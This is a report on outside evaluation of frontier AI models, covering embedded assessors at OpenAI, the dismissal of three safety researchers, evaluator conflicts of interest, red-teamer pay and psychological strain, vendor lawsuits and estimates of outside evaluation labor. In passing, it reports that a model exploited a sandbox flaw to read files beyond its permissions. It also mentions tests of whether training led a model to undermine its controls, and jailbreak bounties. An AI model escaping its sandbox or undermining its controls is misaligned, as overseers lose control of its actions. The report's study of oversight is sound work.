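It is reasonable to want an employee's claim confirmed before publishing it, because the employee may misremember something or pass on a rumor. But the company has the least reason to confirm the most embarrassing claims. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, and Apollo can't see the logs, it depends on OpenAI to confirm the failure.

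OpenAI also keeps a list of employees it has approved to speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. This may be enough when Apollo knows whom it needs to speak to, but it works badly for an employee who wants to raise a problem without telling OpenAI first.

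### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI employees' willingness to speak became a public issue on October 9, 2026, when the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that the researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

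The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety, and that they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

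Both accounts could be partly right. An employee whose job is to help an evaluator could still share something the company had not cleared, and a company could enforce its rules on sharing more harshly against people who had become inconvenient. Outsiders can't judge between the two accounts without seeing the policy, the messages and the instructions Korbak received.

Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the firings expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so this is an advocate's view, but the worry doesn't depend on the researchers being right. If the technical contact for an investigation can lose a job over communication with the investigators, other employees may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. A list of approved employees could reduce this fear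 for those on it, as long as it is clear what they may discuss, but it also gives everyone else another reason to keep quiet.

### The dispute over "employee-level" access

Critics of the November agreements compare them with Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack. Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Evaluators can ask for a document only if they have some idea that it exists, and casual messages are one of the main ways employees learn which documents exist.

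Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's pledge an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but agreed that the program did not meet the pledge. OpenAI had presented the program as fulfilling commitments under what Mowshowitz calls the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

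Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, replied that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", chosen for their importance to key safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Some caution is fair. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* acknowledges that evaluators working on site may come across secrets unrelated to their task, and that developers may fear reputational or legal trouble from what evaluators find. It suggests measures such as supervising evaluators, separating them physically from unrelated work and limiting what they take away. These protect secrets without necessarily narrowing what evaluators can ask. The lack of standards is a weaker reason for caution, because there were also no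 standards when Altman chose the phrase "employee-like access".

The evaluators don't claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. It calls the pilot a first step and says that it and OpenAI intend to do a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. In September, Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* that outside testers need access equivalent to an employee's. By accepting less, Apollo gained a chance to learn something and to negotiate for more, but it also let OpenAI announce an embedded assessment with Apollo's name attached.

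In early December, Apollo complained about the access OpenAI gave it in practice. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

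They are probably right if the access stays that narrow. Suppose there is a 20% chance that some part of a model's training encouraged it to undermine its controls, and that the fault is equally likely to be in any of ten parts. If Apollo examines one part perfectly and finds nothing, the chance of a fault somewhere falls only to about 18%, whereas finding a fault would be very informative. A narrow assessment can therefore justify alarm much more easily than reassurance, and OpenAI would be wrong to treat a clean result as support for all four of the claims Apollo set out to test.

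Apollo's complaint is also some evidence that the right to describe limits works. If the contract had made its terms confidential, Meinke might not have been able to say any of this until the pilot was over, or at all.

### Fees, donations and products

Evaluators also differ in what they accept from the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations. Transluce is taking none for the OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI is providing it with devices and a workspace. Refusing fees makes it easier to publish an unwelcome report, since the evaluator has no income from the company to lose. But donors then have to pay the salaries, so readers need to know who the donors are and whether they have a stake in the result.

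Testing firms normally charge for their work, which lets them hire specialists without relying on donations. Fees don't make a firm's findings wrong, but the risk of bias grows with the share of income that comes from one customer. A firm that gets 5% of its revenue from OpenAI can afford to lose the contract, while one that gets 60% may have to lay off staff. OpenAI's rule against paying for particular results applies equally to both.

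Selling other products to developers creates a further conflict of interest. Goodfire uses its own commercial platform in the OpenAI pilot, so a successful assessment also demonstrates the platform to a possible customer. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but OpenAI could still be a very valuable customer. The conflict matters less here than it would for METR, because Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, not to give the public a verdict.

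Apollo's website promotes a product called Watcher alongside its research. Whether this creates a conflict depends on who buys it. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with frontier developers, so Apollo could sell Watcher to hospitals or banks but would have a problem if OpenAI became a major customer. If an evaluator published the share of its income from each developer, readers could check for such conflicts, and the evaluator would reveal much less about its business than if it published its contracts.

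### What the law asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, has the strongest wording on outside evaluation. Signatories commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models. The Code makes exceptions for models similarly safe to one already assessed, and for developers that search early but can't find a qualified evaluator.

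California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. They must also report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer could comply by disclosing that it used none. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. The auditor could confirm that a company had published and followed its safety plan without judging whether the plan was good enough.

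OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official document under both the California law and the EU Code, states that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, including independent evaluators. This wording fits California's law, which leaves the choice to the developer, but it is weaker than the Code's commitment. OpenAI may do more in practice than the framework promises.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares embedded evaluators with the officials who work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Those officials have a stronger position because US law provides for inspection in their industries. Apollo and Transluce are inside OpenAI by agreement, and Transluce's larger assessment in 2027 will depend on OpenAI agreeing again.

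## What are the conditions of the work?

The METR and Apollo evaluators who work with OpenAI are employees of their own organizations. People who test models through a data-labor vendor mostly work as independent contractors, with no salary between projects and few of an employee's legal protections. Experts on call are somewhere in between, because they test for only a few hours a year and the pay supplements the income from their main job.

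### Advertised pay and actual earnings

Mercor's *AI Safety Red Teamer*, a job advertisement from July 2026, offers $70 to $84 an hour. Applicants need a degree and at least five years' experience in a relevant field, such as cybersecurity or investigative journalism. Other published rates are often for AI training work in general. New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025) reports a former worker's claim that Scale AI promised $25 to $40 an hour on Outlier, its contractor platform. At the top end, EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* also mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in one hour as another contractor did in a week.

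| Work | Date | Hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI training on Scale's Outlier platform | Lawsuit of December 2024 | $25–40, allegedly promised |
| Two-month red-teaming contract at Trajectory Labs | November 2025 | $50–80, advertised |
| Red teaming through Mercor | July 2026 | $70–84, advertised |
| AI training by civil rights attorneys | October 2026 | Up to $400, advertised |

The jobs in the table differ too much to show whether pay for red teaming is rising. A full year of 1,800 hours at Mercor's rate would pay $126,000 to $151,200. A developer's employee also gets benefits and steadier work, so an equal salary would be worth more.

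Few contractors are likely to get 1,800 hours. Mercor reportedly paid contractors about two thirds of its $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026. Split among the 30,000 weekly workers it reported in October, that is about $525 a week each, or less than 7 hours' pay at the midpoint of the red-teaming pay range. The average would be higher if fewer people worked in the first half of the year, but most contractors probably either earn much less per hour than red teamers or work part-time.

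Unpaid time lowers earnings further. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a study in which platform workers were unpaid for about 34% of their working time. If that share applied to red teaming, a contractor on $77 an hour would earn about $51 per hour worked. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch they had worked roughly five hours a day for three days and earned $20 to $30, or at most $2 an hour. Outlier then suspended the account for an alleged policy breach and paid nothing. The company replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions.

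Some outside experts receive no cash. Gillespie and colleagues write that developers reward experts, such as those who tested GPT-4, with prestige, job opportunities or credits for using the models, but OpenAI's 2023 network paid members for project time. Credits may be worth almost as much as cash to a computer scientist who already pays to use the models, while a physician may have no use for them.

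### Contracts without guaranteed hours

Mercor's red teamers can work remotely and choose their own schedules, but the advertisement promises no minimum number of hours. It says Mercor may extend, shorten or end projects early, depending on "needs and performance". A contractor who turned down other work for an eight-week project at 35 hours a week and $77 an hour would earn $21,560 if it ran in full. If it closed after three weeks, the contractor would earn $8,085 and need other work for the remaining five.

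Some red teamers have more security, such as those Mercor recruits as employees of the staffing company Cincinnatus. An expert with a university post can treat a cancelled campaign as a minor loss. Short contracts are much riskier for someone who depends on them for rent than for someone who tests models occasionally.

Workers paid by the task also bear the risk that it will take longer than the vendor expects. If a $30 task is meant to take an hour but takes 90 minutes, the worker earns $20 an hour. This can affect the quality of safety work, because a worker who takes extra time to think carefully about an answer earns less per hour. Bloomberg Law's *AI Trainers Get Little Time to Create Safety Data, Suit Says* (2024) describes a complaint that Scale allowed too little time for drafting responses to questions about self-harm and violence.

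Non-disclosure agreements can stop contractors from describing their work, which makes these conditions harder to change. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024) note in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* that these agreements often make red teaming opaque to researchers as well. Their proposal for a research workshop, whose contributors included OpenAI and Microsoft staff, treated red teamers' pay, recruitment and well-being as open questions. Contractors who can't describe a project may also struggle to cite it as experience when applying for the next one.

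### The strain of playing the adversary

Red teamers often have to imagine what a harasser or terrorist would ask, keep the conversation going and study the result. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". They argue that it can cause harm beyond the distress of seeing violent or sexual material, because the tester helps create it. The harm may include moral injury, which is guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's moral beliefs.

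Pendse and colleagues base their argument on existing research rather than new interviews. Studies have found more symptoms of post-traumatic stress among US veterans who killed people in war, even after accounting for their exposure to violence. Red teamers know that the other party is a machine, but Pendse and colleagues also cite a virtual reality experiment in which participants showed physical signs of stress when giving electric shocks to a simulated learner they knew wasn't real. The signs were weaker when the learner communicated only by text, but still above the baseline.

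That experiment makes the hazard plausible, but a faster heartbeat during a session doesn't show how often the work causes lasting illness or months of nightmares. Pendse and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which red teamers reported intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and guilt, and some felt worse about themselves as they got better at the job. But the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study generally felt positive about their tasks. They could choose their topics, which may have helped them avoid the ones that upset them most.

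Because red teaming is new, Pendse and colleagues look for coping methods in four older professions.

| Profession | Similar part of red teaming | Method that red teamers could adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Playing a malicious person | Debriefing with others, and routines for stepping out of the role |
| Therapists | Thinking constantly about harm | A varied caseload and regular reminders of the work's purpose |
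| Conflict photographers | Recording disturbing scenes | Learning one's own early signs of stress and limiting exposure when they appear |
| Content moderators | Reviewing harmful material repeatedly | Smaller images, muted sound and support from colleagues |

Actors may move to another room to step out of a role. A red teamer who works at home could use a separate computer profile and chat application for testing, then close both after each session. These methods are cheap, but Pendse and colleagues don't test them on red teamers, so it is unclear how much they would help.

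The evidence on formal counseling is mixed. In one study, content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, as were those with access to mental health services, but those who used the services were not significantly less distressed. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counseling, so this doesn't show that counseling fails. Some moderators also feared that a counselor would report them to their employer, or that describing the material would traumatize the counselor. Paid time to talk with other red teamers may therefore be more useful than a counseling phone line they don't use.

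Contractors often lack health insurance that would pay for treatment. Pendse and colleagues suggest an organization like SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union, which offers health coverage to members who earn about $27,540 or work enough days. At $77 an hour, a red teamer would reach that threshold after about 358 hours. Such an organization could help people who move between long contracts, but someone who tests for 10 hours a year would need coverage from their main employer.

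### Interviews with red teamers in China

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work, recruited through professional and social networks and then through participants' referrals. More than half had less than a year's experience. Only two were outsourced red teamers. Nine worked inside organizations as red teamers, engineers or a product manager, five were university researchers, and one was an outside expert on risk, so the study is mainly about staff and academics.

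Red teamers often had low status. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the "blue team", which defends the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Testing also tended to come late, when a serious finding could delay the product and embarrass the people who had built it.

Both outsourced red teamers described pressure to go easy on the defenders. One red teamer's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders should win. The other had helped to break into a weather prediction system and generate false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might be useful for publicity, but ordered the team to stop once it became clear that the defenders couldn't fix the flaw. Two accounts can't show how common this is, but they suggest that insecure work can make test results less reliable as well as making testers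 unhappy, because contractors who expect to lose the next project for being too successful have a reason to find less.

Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One outsourced red teamer said the company expected workers to look after their own mental health, and others relied on colleagues. Participants found images and video particularly hard, especially when they had to label large amounts of sexual or violent material.

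Ren and colleagues also report that managers gradually moved work on AI-generated pornography from men to women. The evidence comes mainly from one woman, an internal red teamer at an e-commerce company. Men who were uncomfortable with the work moved to other tasks or left, and managers came to see women as more "stable". She recalled a male colleague who said the material had affected his sex life. Another participant, a male university researcher, described people dismissing men's objections as a cultural misunderstanding.

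The account is detailed and worrying, but it can't establish a pattern across the industry because only two of the 17 participants were women and the study didn't compare how companies assigned the work. A developer could check for the problem by recording who reviews sexual material, how long they spend on it and whether requests to move to other work succeed equally often for men and women.

### How far the comparison with content moderation goes

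Gillespie and colleagues compare red teaming with the moderation of social media posts. Workers in both deal with hate speech, self-harm, child abuse and graphic violence. Social media companies first relied on their own employees' judgment, then sent much of the work to contractors, many of them overseas. Gillespie and colleagues see AI companies starting to do the same and warn that secrecy could again hide the psychological harm until workers have already suffered it.

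The essay by Gillespie and colleagues presents no new data, so its comparison of red teamers with content moderators is a reason to investigate harm, but not an estimate of it. The comparison fits best when contractors spend full days producing and grading disturbing material. Some moderators review thousands of images or videos a day. A red teamer may see fewer, but has to invent the requests and may spend hours in one conversation. The essay compares this with undercover policing, in which officers who regularly break rules for a good purpose can lose their sense of self.

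The comparison is much weaker for most expert panels. A biologist on the ChatGPT Agent panel spent at most 5 hours testing the model, while a contractor who worked 35 hours a week for eight weeks would spend 280. The biologist might worry about the model's abilities, but would see little of the violent or sexual material that harms moderators. Specialists are also more likely to have other income, which makes it easier for them to refuse an assignment.

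Short assignments can still be distressing when the subject is violent. Pendse and colleagues quote Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who wrote in the Boston Globe about their own red teaming and expected to remember one gruesome image for far too long. High pay doesn't prevent such distress, and the risk would be better judged by what a person sees, for how long, and whether they can stop without losing money.

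A lack of complaints is also a poor measure of safety. Gillespie and colleagues criticize the claim that a red-teaming event at DEF CON was safe because nobody used the therapists on call. People may have felt embarrassed, not recognized their distress, or developed symptoms later. Automation could reduce the total amount of harmful material that people see, but it could also leave them with the strangest and most disturbing cases, which might make each remaining hour harder.

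### Lawsuits and vendors' replies

Workers have sued the three best-known vendors. Most of the cases concern AI training in general, but some of the workers' tasks involve safety. Clarkson Law Firm's *AI Taskers and Trainers* lists attempts to elicit harmful responses among the work its clients do.

| Case | Main allegation | Known stage |
|---|---|---|
| McKinney v. Scale AI, December 2024 | Scale wrongly classified workers as independent contractors | $12.5 million settlement with preliminary court approval |
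| Schuster v. Scale AI, January 2025 | Disturbing work caused psychological injury | Filed in federal court; outcome unclear |
| Agape v. Scale AI and HireArt, May 2025 | Wage theft and other labor violations | Filed in state court; outcome unclear |
| Class action against Surge AI, May 2025 | Surge wrongly classified workers as contractors | Filed in state court; outcome unclear |
| White v. Mercor, May 2026 | Mercor wrongly classified more than 30,000 workers | Mercor requested arbitration in June 2026 |

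Scale AI's $12.5 million settlement covers people who worked for the company while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. According to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, an article by the employment law firm King & Siegel, the complaint alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates and moved them to worse-paid projects without notice. Scale denies liability.

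California treats a worker as an employee unless the company can prove three things: that it doesn't control how the person works, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the person has an independent business doing the same kind of work. Scale would have had trouble proving the second, because it sells the data its contractors produce. A security consultant with several clients would meet the third condition much more easily than someone who works only through Outlier. The employment lawyer Lou Pechman, quoted in *Scale AI Under Fire in Suit Filed by Former Worker*, thought the alleged facts would make the workers employees under any standard. But Scale settled, so no court has tested the allegations at trial.

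Workers suing Surge AI make a similar argument, claiming a right to the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, according to *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) describes an allegation that Mercor used contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Mercor wants the worker to take that dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to court, according to *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit* (Morse, 2026). If the judge agrees, a public ruling on how Mercor treats its whole workforce will become much less likely.

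Government action has been less successful for workers. Gazetteer SF reported that the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of Scale on May 9, 2025, the day a former employee filed the Agape case. Scale told Reuters it was "pleased with the update" (Babu, 2025, *US Department of Labor closes investigation into Scale AI*). Closing an investigation doesn't settle workers' claims under state law, and the California settlement came later.

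Schuster is the case that bears most directly on the psychological hazards of red teaming. *AI Trainers Exposed to ‘Deeply Unsettling’ Content File Suit* (Morgante, 2025) reports that workers accused Scale and two related companies of negligence and of failing to disclose how disturbing the work would be. According to Workforce Bulletin's *Training Artificial Intelligence and Employer Liability*, some said they had to hold hours-long conversations with an AI system about suicide, child sexual abuse or violence while it kept asking follow-up questions. They say they developed depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress without adequate warning or support.

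Scale says it warns people about sensitive material in advance, lets them opt out at any time and provides wellness programs. These safeguards are sensible if they work as described, but an opt-out protects a contractor much better when other work is available at similar pay. If refusing a violent project means earning nothing that week, some people will continue even when they know it is harming them. Scale also says it complies with the law and tries to keep pay at or above local living-wage standards.

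A developer that uses a vendor may still owe the vendor's workers a duty of care. In a case about TikTok moderators, a judge found that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had to use reasonable care once it controlled even one aspect of their work. Courthouse News reports that setting unreasonable productivity standards might breach that duty. A court could apply similar reasoning to an AI developer that sets the time limit for a disturbing task. However, the same judge dismissed a claim under California's unfair competition law because the moderators worked outside the state.

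Monitoring is another source of disputes. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven proposed class actions after Mercor's data breach. The exposed information included biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb filed five complaints over Scale's tracking of people on Outlier. Outlier has 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should Big Tech know what you're working on?* (2026). Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026) reports that Scale rejected the allegations, saying it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November.

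Vendors have a reason to check who is working and whether a chatbot is doing the worker's job. But screenshots taken by monitoring software can capture a private message or a medical record, and workers may have to accept the software to get paid. Vendors could reduce the risk by taking fewer screenshots, deleting them quickly and letting workers see and challenge the evidence before they lose an account.

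## How much evaluation labor lies outside permanent headcount?

A developer could use hundreds of outside testers and still rely on employees for nearly all of its evaluation, because many outsiders work for only a few hours. The share of working time is a better measure than the number of people:

outside share = outside person-years / (outside person-years + in-house person-years)

A person-year is one person's full-time work for a year, or 1,800 hours. If outsiders spend 18,000 hours a year on a company's evaluations and employees spend 162,000, the outsiders supply 10 of the 100 person-years, or 10%.

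Both parts of the formula have to cover the same work. Here that work includes designing and running tests, attacking models and safeguards, grading answers and analyzing results, but not repairing faults or ordinary computer security. For example, OpenAI reports that it works with the security company SpecterOps on continuous attacks against its corporate and cloud systems. This is red teaming by outsiders, but it is excluded because it targets the company's systems rather than a model.

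### Three counting rules

The answer also depends on which outsiders count.

| Counting rule | Whose hours count as outside labor |
|---|---|
| Directed labor | People the developer pays and directs: network members, panel experts and vendor contractors |
| Paid labor | Directed labor, plus the paid staff of testing firms and independent evaluators |
| All outside labor | Paid labor, plus contest entrants, volunteers and government testers |

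The directed-labor rule is better for studying how a developer staffs its own testing, while counting all outside labor is better for studying how much outside scrutiny a model receives. The paid-labor rule includes METR's staff, even though METR takes no fee from developers, because its evaluators earn salaries for their work, whoever funds them.

Some testers are hard to classify as inside or outside labor under any rule. The red teamers whom Mercor recruits for a staffing company work alongside a lab's researchers but outside its permanent headcount. If a lab moved 20 employees to such a company, its outside labor would rise by 20 person-years even though the same people tested the model. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, is also hard to classify. Its members are outsiders to OpenAI, but Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models and has its own reasons to test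 them.

### What developers disclose about testers

The table lists what is known about outside testing of selected models. Several 2025 entries come from a Future of Life Institute comparison that drew partly on a survey of the companies. A dash means there is no confirmed figure, though the developer may have published one.

| Model | Outside people | Hours | Outside organizations | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
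| GPT-4 (2023) | More than 50 | — | — | Up to 7 months |
| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100 | — | — | About 4 months |
| o3 (2025) | — | — | At least 5 | — |
| ChatGPT Agent (2025) | 16 red teamers and 7 panel experts, plus contractors | 21–35 for the panel | CAISI and an unnamed vendor, at least | — |
| GPT-5 (2025) | — | — | 9 | Longest access: 2–3 weeks |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | — | — | 4 private red-teaming organizations, plus the UK institute, Apollo Research and METR | Over a month for the private organizations |
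| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | — | — | 4 private red-teaming organizations; also Irregular, SecureBio and Gray Swan | — |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | — | — | UK institute and Apollo Research | — |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | More than 12 panel experts | — | — | — |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | — | Over 1,000 in a bug bounty | Several, unnamed | — |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | — | — | UK institute, at least | — |
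| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | — | — | Unnamed | Longest access: 3–5 weeks |
| Gemini 3 (2025) | — | — | At least 4 | — |
| Llama 4 (2025) | — | — | None mentioned | — |

The hours column matters most for measuring labor, but it has the fewest entries. Its two figures cover only part of the testing. The ChatGPT Agent figure excludes the 16 red teamers, and the Fable 5 figure excludes the security organizations that also attacked the model.

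The Fable 5 hours may not be outside labor. Puresource News reports that participants in an "internal" bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Bug bounties usually pay outsiders for the flaws they find, so "internal" may only mean that Anthropic ran the program. But if employees did the testing, the hours count as in-house labor.

OpenAI counted individual testers for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it mostly counts organizations in its 2026 system cards. An organization could assign one tester or 20, so the testing labor behind GPT-6 Astra is harder to estimate than that behind GPT-4o, even though OpenAI now describes some of the testing in more detail. The Astra card mentions 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists who attended a two-day workshop, but they helped OpenAI plan for more dangerous future models rather than testing Astra. At 7 hours a day, they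 supplied about 350 hours, or 0.2 person-years.

Duration is a poor substitute for hours worked because it usually measures how long evaluators had access. Three weeks of access to GPT-5 could mean three weeks of full-time work or a few afternoons. Three weeks is also the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had, so others may have had less.

Anthropic and Google also disclose little about the labor behind their outside testing. Anthropic says that an unnamed partner saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to reach, but this finding could have come from a large team or a single tester. Google paid outside groups to test Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its own experts then rated the severity of what they found and wrote the reports, so the outside work created more work for employees. The safety scores in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model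 card come from automated evaluations, so they do not show how much human testing the model received.

### Why counts of people mislead

If a red-teaming network's 100 members each work 10 hours a year, they supply 1,000 hours, or about 0.6 person-years at 1,800 hours per person-year. Apollo Research's six people at OpenAI will supply 2 person-years if they work full-time for four months. It would take 360 network members to match those six people, and 18,000 to match an in-house team of 100 working full-time for a year.

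GPT-4o had the largest expert red-teaming campaign in the table by number of people. Its 170 places across four phases add up to 0.9 person-years at the 10 hours per place assumed earlier, or 3.8 person-years at 40 hours.

The testers did at most roughly 13 person-years of work, assuming everyone worked 35 hours a week through four equal phases of four weeks. The total was probably much lower, since many of the experts presumably had other jobs. More than 100 testers may therefore have done no more work than one to four employees would in a year.

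Contests can have the same problem. If each attempt took two minutes, the 272,000 attempts in the Gray Swan contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied would take about 9,100 hours, or five person-years. But 464 entrants will probably try a wider range of attacks than five employees would. A developer that wants many languages or unusual ideas may reasonably prefer 100 people for 10 hours each to one person for 1,000.

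Even if OpenAI published the membership total for its Red Teaming Network, it would be hard to convert into labor. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* says the network includes research institutions and civil society organizations as well as individual experts. One member could therefore be a chemist available for a few hours or a research group with several staff.

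### The missing in-house figure

Permanent evaluation staff are less well documented than outside labor. No major developer seems to publish how many employees evaluate its models, so there is no published range to compare with the estimates of outside labor. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI no credit on an indicator that asks for an organization chart with the headcount, or share of headcount, of each team that develops and deploys the model. The indicator's sample answer is only a few lines long and gives the number of people on safety and on each of the other teams.

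Developers have published a few partial figures. The number of testers can overstate the amount of work, for in-house testing as well as outside testing. For example, more than 50 Microsoft employees tested the Bing chatbot, but if each spent three hours a week on it, together they did the work of about four full-time staff.

Google's Content Adversarial Red Team completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to the company's *Progress Report* (2026). That would total 1.4 person-years if each exercise took one person a 7-hour day, or 13.6 if each took two people a full week. The report's description of the exercises doesn't show which estimate is closer. This team also does only part of Google's testing.

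The estimates below therefore assume 50, 100 or 300 in-house person-years a year, round numbers chosen to cover a wide range. A company's total could fall below 50 if it counts only specialist evaluators, or exceed 300 if it counts every engineer who runs a safety test.

### Low and high estimates

The next table estimates a year of outside labor for a hypothetical large developer, combining practices that several companies have disclosed. Where the number of people or hours is unknown, the table uses an assumed figure.

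| Outside labor | Basis of the estimate | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network members | 100 people at 10 hours; then GPT-4o's 170 places at 10 or 40 hours | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Panel experts | ChatGPT Agent's panel; 262 physicians at 10 hours; GDPval's 9,200 hours | 0.02 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Vendor contractors | 0%, 5% or 20% of a project of 500,000 hours | 0 | 13.9 | 55.6 |
| Testing firms | Four firms for five weeks at each of three launches, with one, three or five people per firm | 1.2 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
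| Independent evaluators | Apollo's 2 person-years, plus 0, 1 or 2 for others | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Contests and bounties | A 1,000-hour bounty, up to a quarter of a 20,000-hour contest with four sponsors | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Government testers | Two people for three months, or four or eight people for six | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

All estimates are in person-years. The low share combines the low outside estimates with 300 in-house person-years, and the high share combines the high outside estimates with 50 in-house person-years.

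| Counting rule | Low share | Middle share | High share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed labor | 0.2% | 14% | 56% |
| Paid labor | 1.2% | 19% | 60% |
| All outside labor | 1.6% | 21% | 62% |

The range is too wide to support a single figure, and the middle column is an illustration rather than a best estimate. To show which missing facts matter most, the next table starts from the middle column's 19% share under the paid-labor rule and changes one assumption at a time.

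| Assumption changed | From | To | Outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor labor spent on evaluation | 0 person-years | 56 person-years | 8% to 39% |
| In-house labor | 300 person-years | 50 person-years | 7% to 31% |
| All other paid outside labor | 3.7 person-years | 18.7 person-years | 15% to 25% |
| Counting rule | Directed labor | All outside labor | 14% to 21% |

The estimated share of evaluation labor outside permanent headcount depends most on vendor labor, which changes it by 31 percentage points, and second most on the size of the in-house team. The hours worked by network members, panels, testing firms and independent evaluators affect it much less, even though system cards describe these groups in far more detail than they describe contractors.

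The estimate is more certain if vendors are left out, with paid outside specialists supplying between 1% and 27% of the labor. Even on the high estimates, they would do half the work only if the in-house team supplied fewer than about 19 person-years. A large developer could have a team that small if it counted only full-time red teamers, but probably not if it also counted the people who build and run its tests. Outside specialists therefore probably supply a minority of the labor, however important their findings are.

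### Why vendor labor is the largest unknown

A vendor project on the scale Cox described, with 10,000 contractors working 5 hours a week for ten weeks, would supply 500,000 hours, or 278 person-years. That is far more than any expert panel or red-teaming campaign, so a small error in the share that counts as evaluation has a large effect on the estimate of evaluation labor. Each percentage point adds 2.8 person-years, more than Apollo's whole pilot used.

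The true outside share could be close to zero, because most vendor work seems to be for training models and some evaluations use very little contractor time. At two hours each, for example, 100 contractors in the ChatGPT Agent study would have supplied only 200 hours. But a large developer probably has more than one vendor project a year. If it used 500,000 contractor hours, all for evaluation, outsiders would supply 74% of the labor with the other assumptions at their middle values.

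Even a developer with complete timesheets would have to decide how to count work that serves both training and evaluation. Suppose contractors spend 100,000 hours writing rubrics that the company uses both to reward a model during training and to score its final version. Counting all the hours as evaluation would add 56 person-years, counting half would add 28, and treating the work as training would add none. A fair rule would be to count the hours spent on test items that the developer keeps out of training and on grading answers to them. This rule would miss some dual-use work, but it would stop a company from presenting its whole training workforce as evaluators.

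In-house evaluation labor is also hard to separate from training work, because a researcher may write a test and use the result to change the training method the same day. But an error in dividing the time of 100 employees can shift the total by at most 100 person-years, while vendors can add or remove thousands of part-time workers within weeks.

### Work that hours do not capture

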